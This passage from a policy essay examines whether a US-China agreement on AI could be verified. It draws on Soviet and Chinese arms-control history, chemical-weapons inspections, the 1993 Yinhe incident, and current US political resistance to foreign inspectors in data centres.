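Dodge and Hochberg make the strongest case against any agreement. They argue that Beijing wants one because it "intends to cheat". In their view, courts would make American firms obey the rules, while party officials would make sure Chinese firms did not. They compare this with German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record. They also think inspection could not help, since inspectors cannot count computing time, model weights or engineering talent. They want Washington to deny China chips, tools and cloud access instead.

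The Soviet record only partly supports them. The biological weapons programme and the Krasnoyarsk radar broke agreements that had no inspections, and Russia's disputed cruise missile appeared after the INF inspections had ended. These cases suggest that a suspicious government should insist on inspectors. However, the CIA judged that American visits in 1994 did not get Russia to declare all its chemical weapons sites.

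Dodge and Hochberg's claim that inspectors cannot count anything useful is too strong. Chips are physical objects, and the chokepoints in their own proposal could also help inspectors estimate how many chips a country has. Dodge and Hochberg are right that smuggling makes such estimates unreliable, and that inspectors could learn little from a count about what the chips are doing. A treaty could also bind American firms more tightly than Chinese ones if Chinese employees were too frightened to report violations. Scher and colleagues' design includes whistleblowers, and Russia's prosecution of Vil Mirzayanov shows how a government may treat them.

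### China's experience of inspectors

China has accepted more inspection than its reputation suggests. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention as an original member in 1997 and declared its former chemical weapons production facilities. International inspectors have since made hundreds of visits, both to ordinary chemical plants and to sites where Japanese forces abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War. Managed access lets a plant protect its trade secrets during an inspection, so Chinese officials and companies already have practice with the kind of compromise that inspecting data centres would require.

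In April 1997 China also agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit troops within 100 kilometres of their shared borders and to let one another's officers verify compliance. That agreement resembles the Stockholm agreement more than anything China has signed with the United States does.

The chemical record is limited evidence. China says it has no chemical weapons, so it has not had to show inspectors an arsenal it means to keep. No member state demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond to one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think states tend not to demand one when the suspected country has a powerful protector, and China, as a permanent member of the Security Council, can protect itself.

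Chinese officials also have reason to distrust inspections based on American intelligence. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of delay, an inspection in a Saudi port found none, but the United States refused to apologise. In China the episode is remembered mainly as a humiliation. During negotiations over the nuclear test ban treaty three years later, China insisted on making inspections harder to approve, and the treaty requires 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve an inspection.

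This history makes some kinds of inspection more likely than others. Panda distinguishes the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on civil nuclear programmes from arms control between rival states. China has long experience of the agency's checks but has never let American officers check its weapons. Its diplomats' language fits this record. In a March address to the chemical weapons organisation, China (2026) put "sovereign equality" first among the principles of Xi's plan for global governance and called for fair and balanced arms control.

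An international body with Chinese officials on its staff would suit this language better than American inspectors living beside a Chinese data centre. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international organisation for AI. In the treaties they studied, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of bilateral cases, while nearly half of the multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors. Washington would probably object to Chinese influence in such an organisation, so Scher and colleagues keep a right for each power to verify the other's compliance independently.

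After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Chinese universities rarely contradict the leadership on such a subject, so the commentary is better evidence of what Beijing wants people to hear than of what it would accept.

### Preparing before the politics allow

Several writers advise governments to work out inspection methods now. In 2023, Baker looked for steps that would make AI agreements easier to verify later. Panda and McKeon argue that politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification, and that technical work should go ahead even when an agreement looks unlikely. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed* cites a request of 28 July 2026 from staff of the major AI developers, who asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development.

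The Soviet case supports this advice well. At Stockholm and in the INF talks, the West had already proposed inspections when Gorbachev changed the Soviet position, and the negotiators finished within months. The chemical weapons agreement of June 1990 had no finished monitoring rules and never took effect. Russia also lacked the money and the plants to destroy its weapons, so finished rules might not have saved the agreement.

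Having drafts ready did not cause the Soviet decisions. Moscow rejected the inspection clause in the American chemical weapons draft of 1984. A government can also draft inspection terms before it is ready to accept them itself. In 1987, American agencies resisted the "anywhere, anytime" inspections their own government had proposed.

AI also changes faster than missiles did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that new capabilities arrive every 6 to 24 months, so a draft as old as NATO's was in 1986 might already be out of date. Work would last longest on problems that change slowly, such as who may enter a data centre, how to count chips, what counts as an incident and how a host may cover its secrets. A numerical limit like 10²⁴ operations would need revision as better software got more out of each operation. Delay could also make an agreement harder to verify, because Scher and colleagues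 expect chips to spread and supply chains to become harder to monitor.

### Inspectors in America

An agreement of this kind would bring Chinese inspectors to American data centres, and the Trump administration opposes much milder arrangements. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said in September that dialogue must not drift towards "global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged coordination on safety. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) had described the same division in September. Xi gives up little by asking for safeguards that Trump will refuse, much as Soviet diplomats in 1987 gave up little by offering to open any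 base in the world when the United States no longer wanted to open its own.

Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* why the leader in a race might refuse inspections. If both countries expect their leads to be temporary, each gains from knowing when the other starts a very large training run. A country that expects its lead to become permanent would lose part of that advantage by agreeing to give notice. The two superpowers had roughly equal nuclear arsenals when they admitted inspectors, and neither expected to win the race outright. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, which gives Washington little reason to let Chinese inspectors into the leading American firms.

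American law already limits inspection of the chemical industry, which is much less valuable than AI. The 1998 law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.
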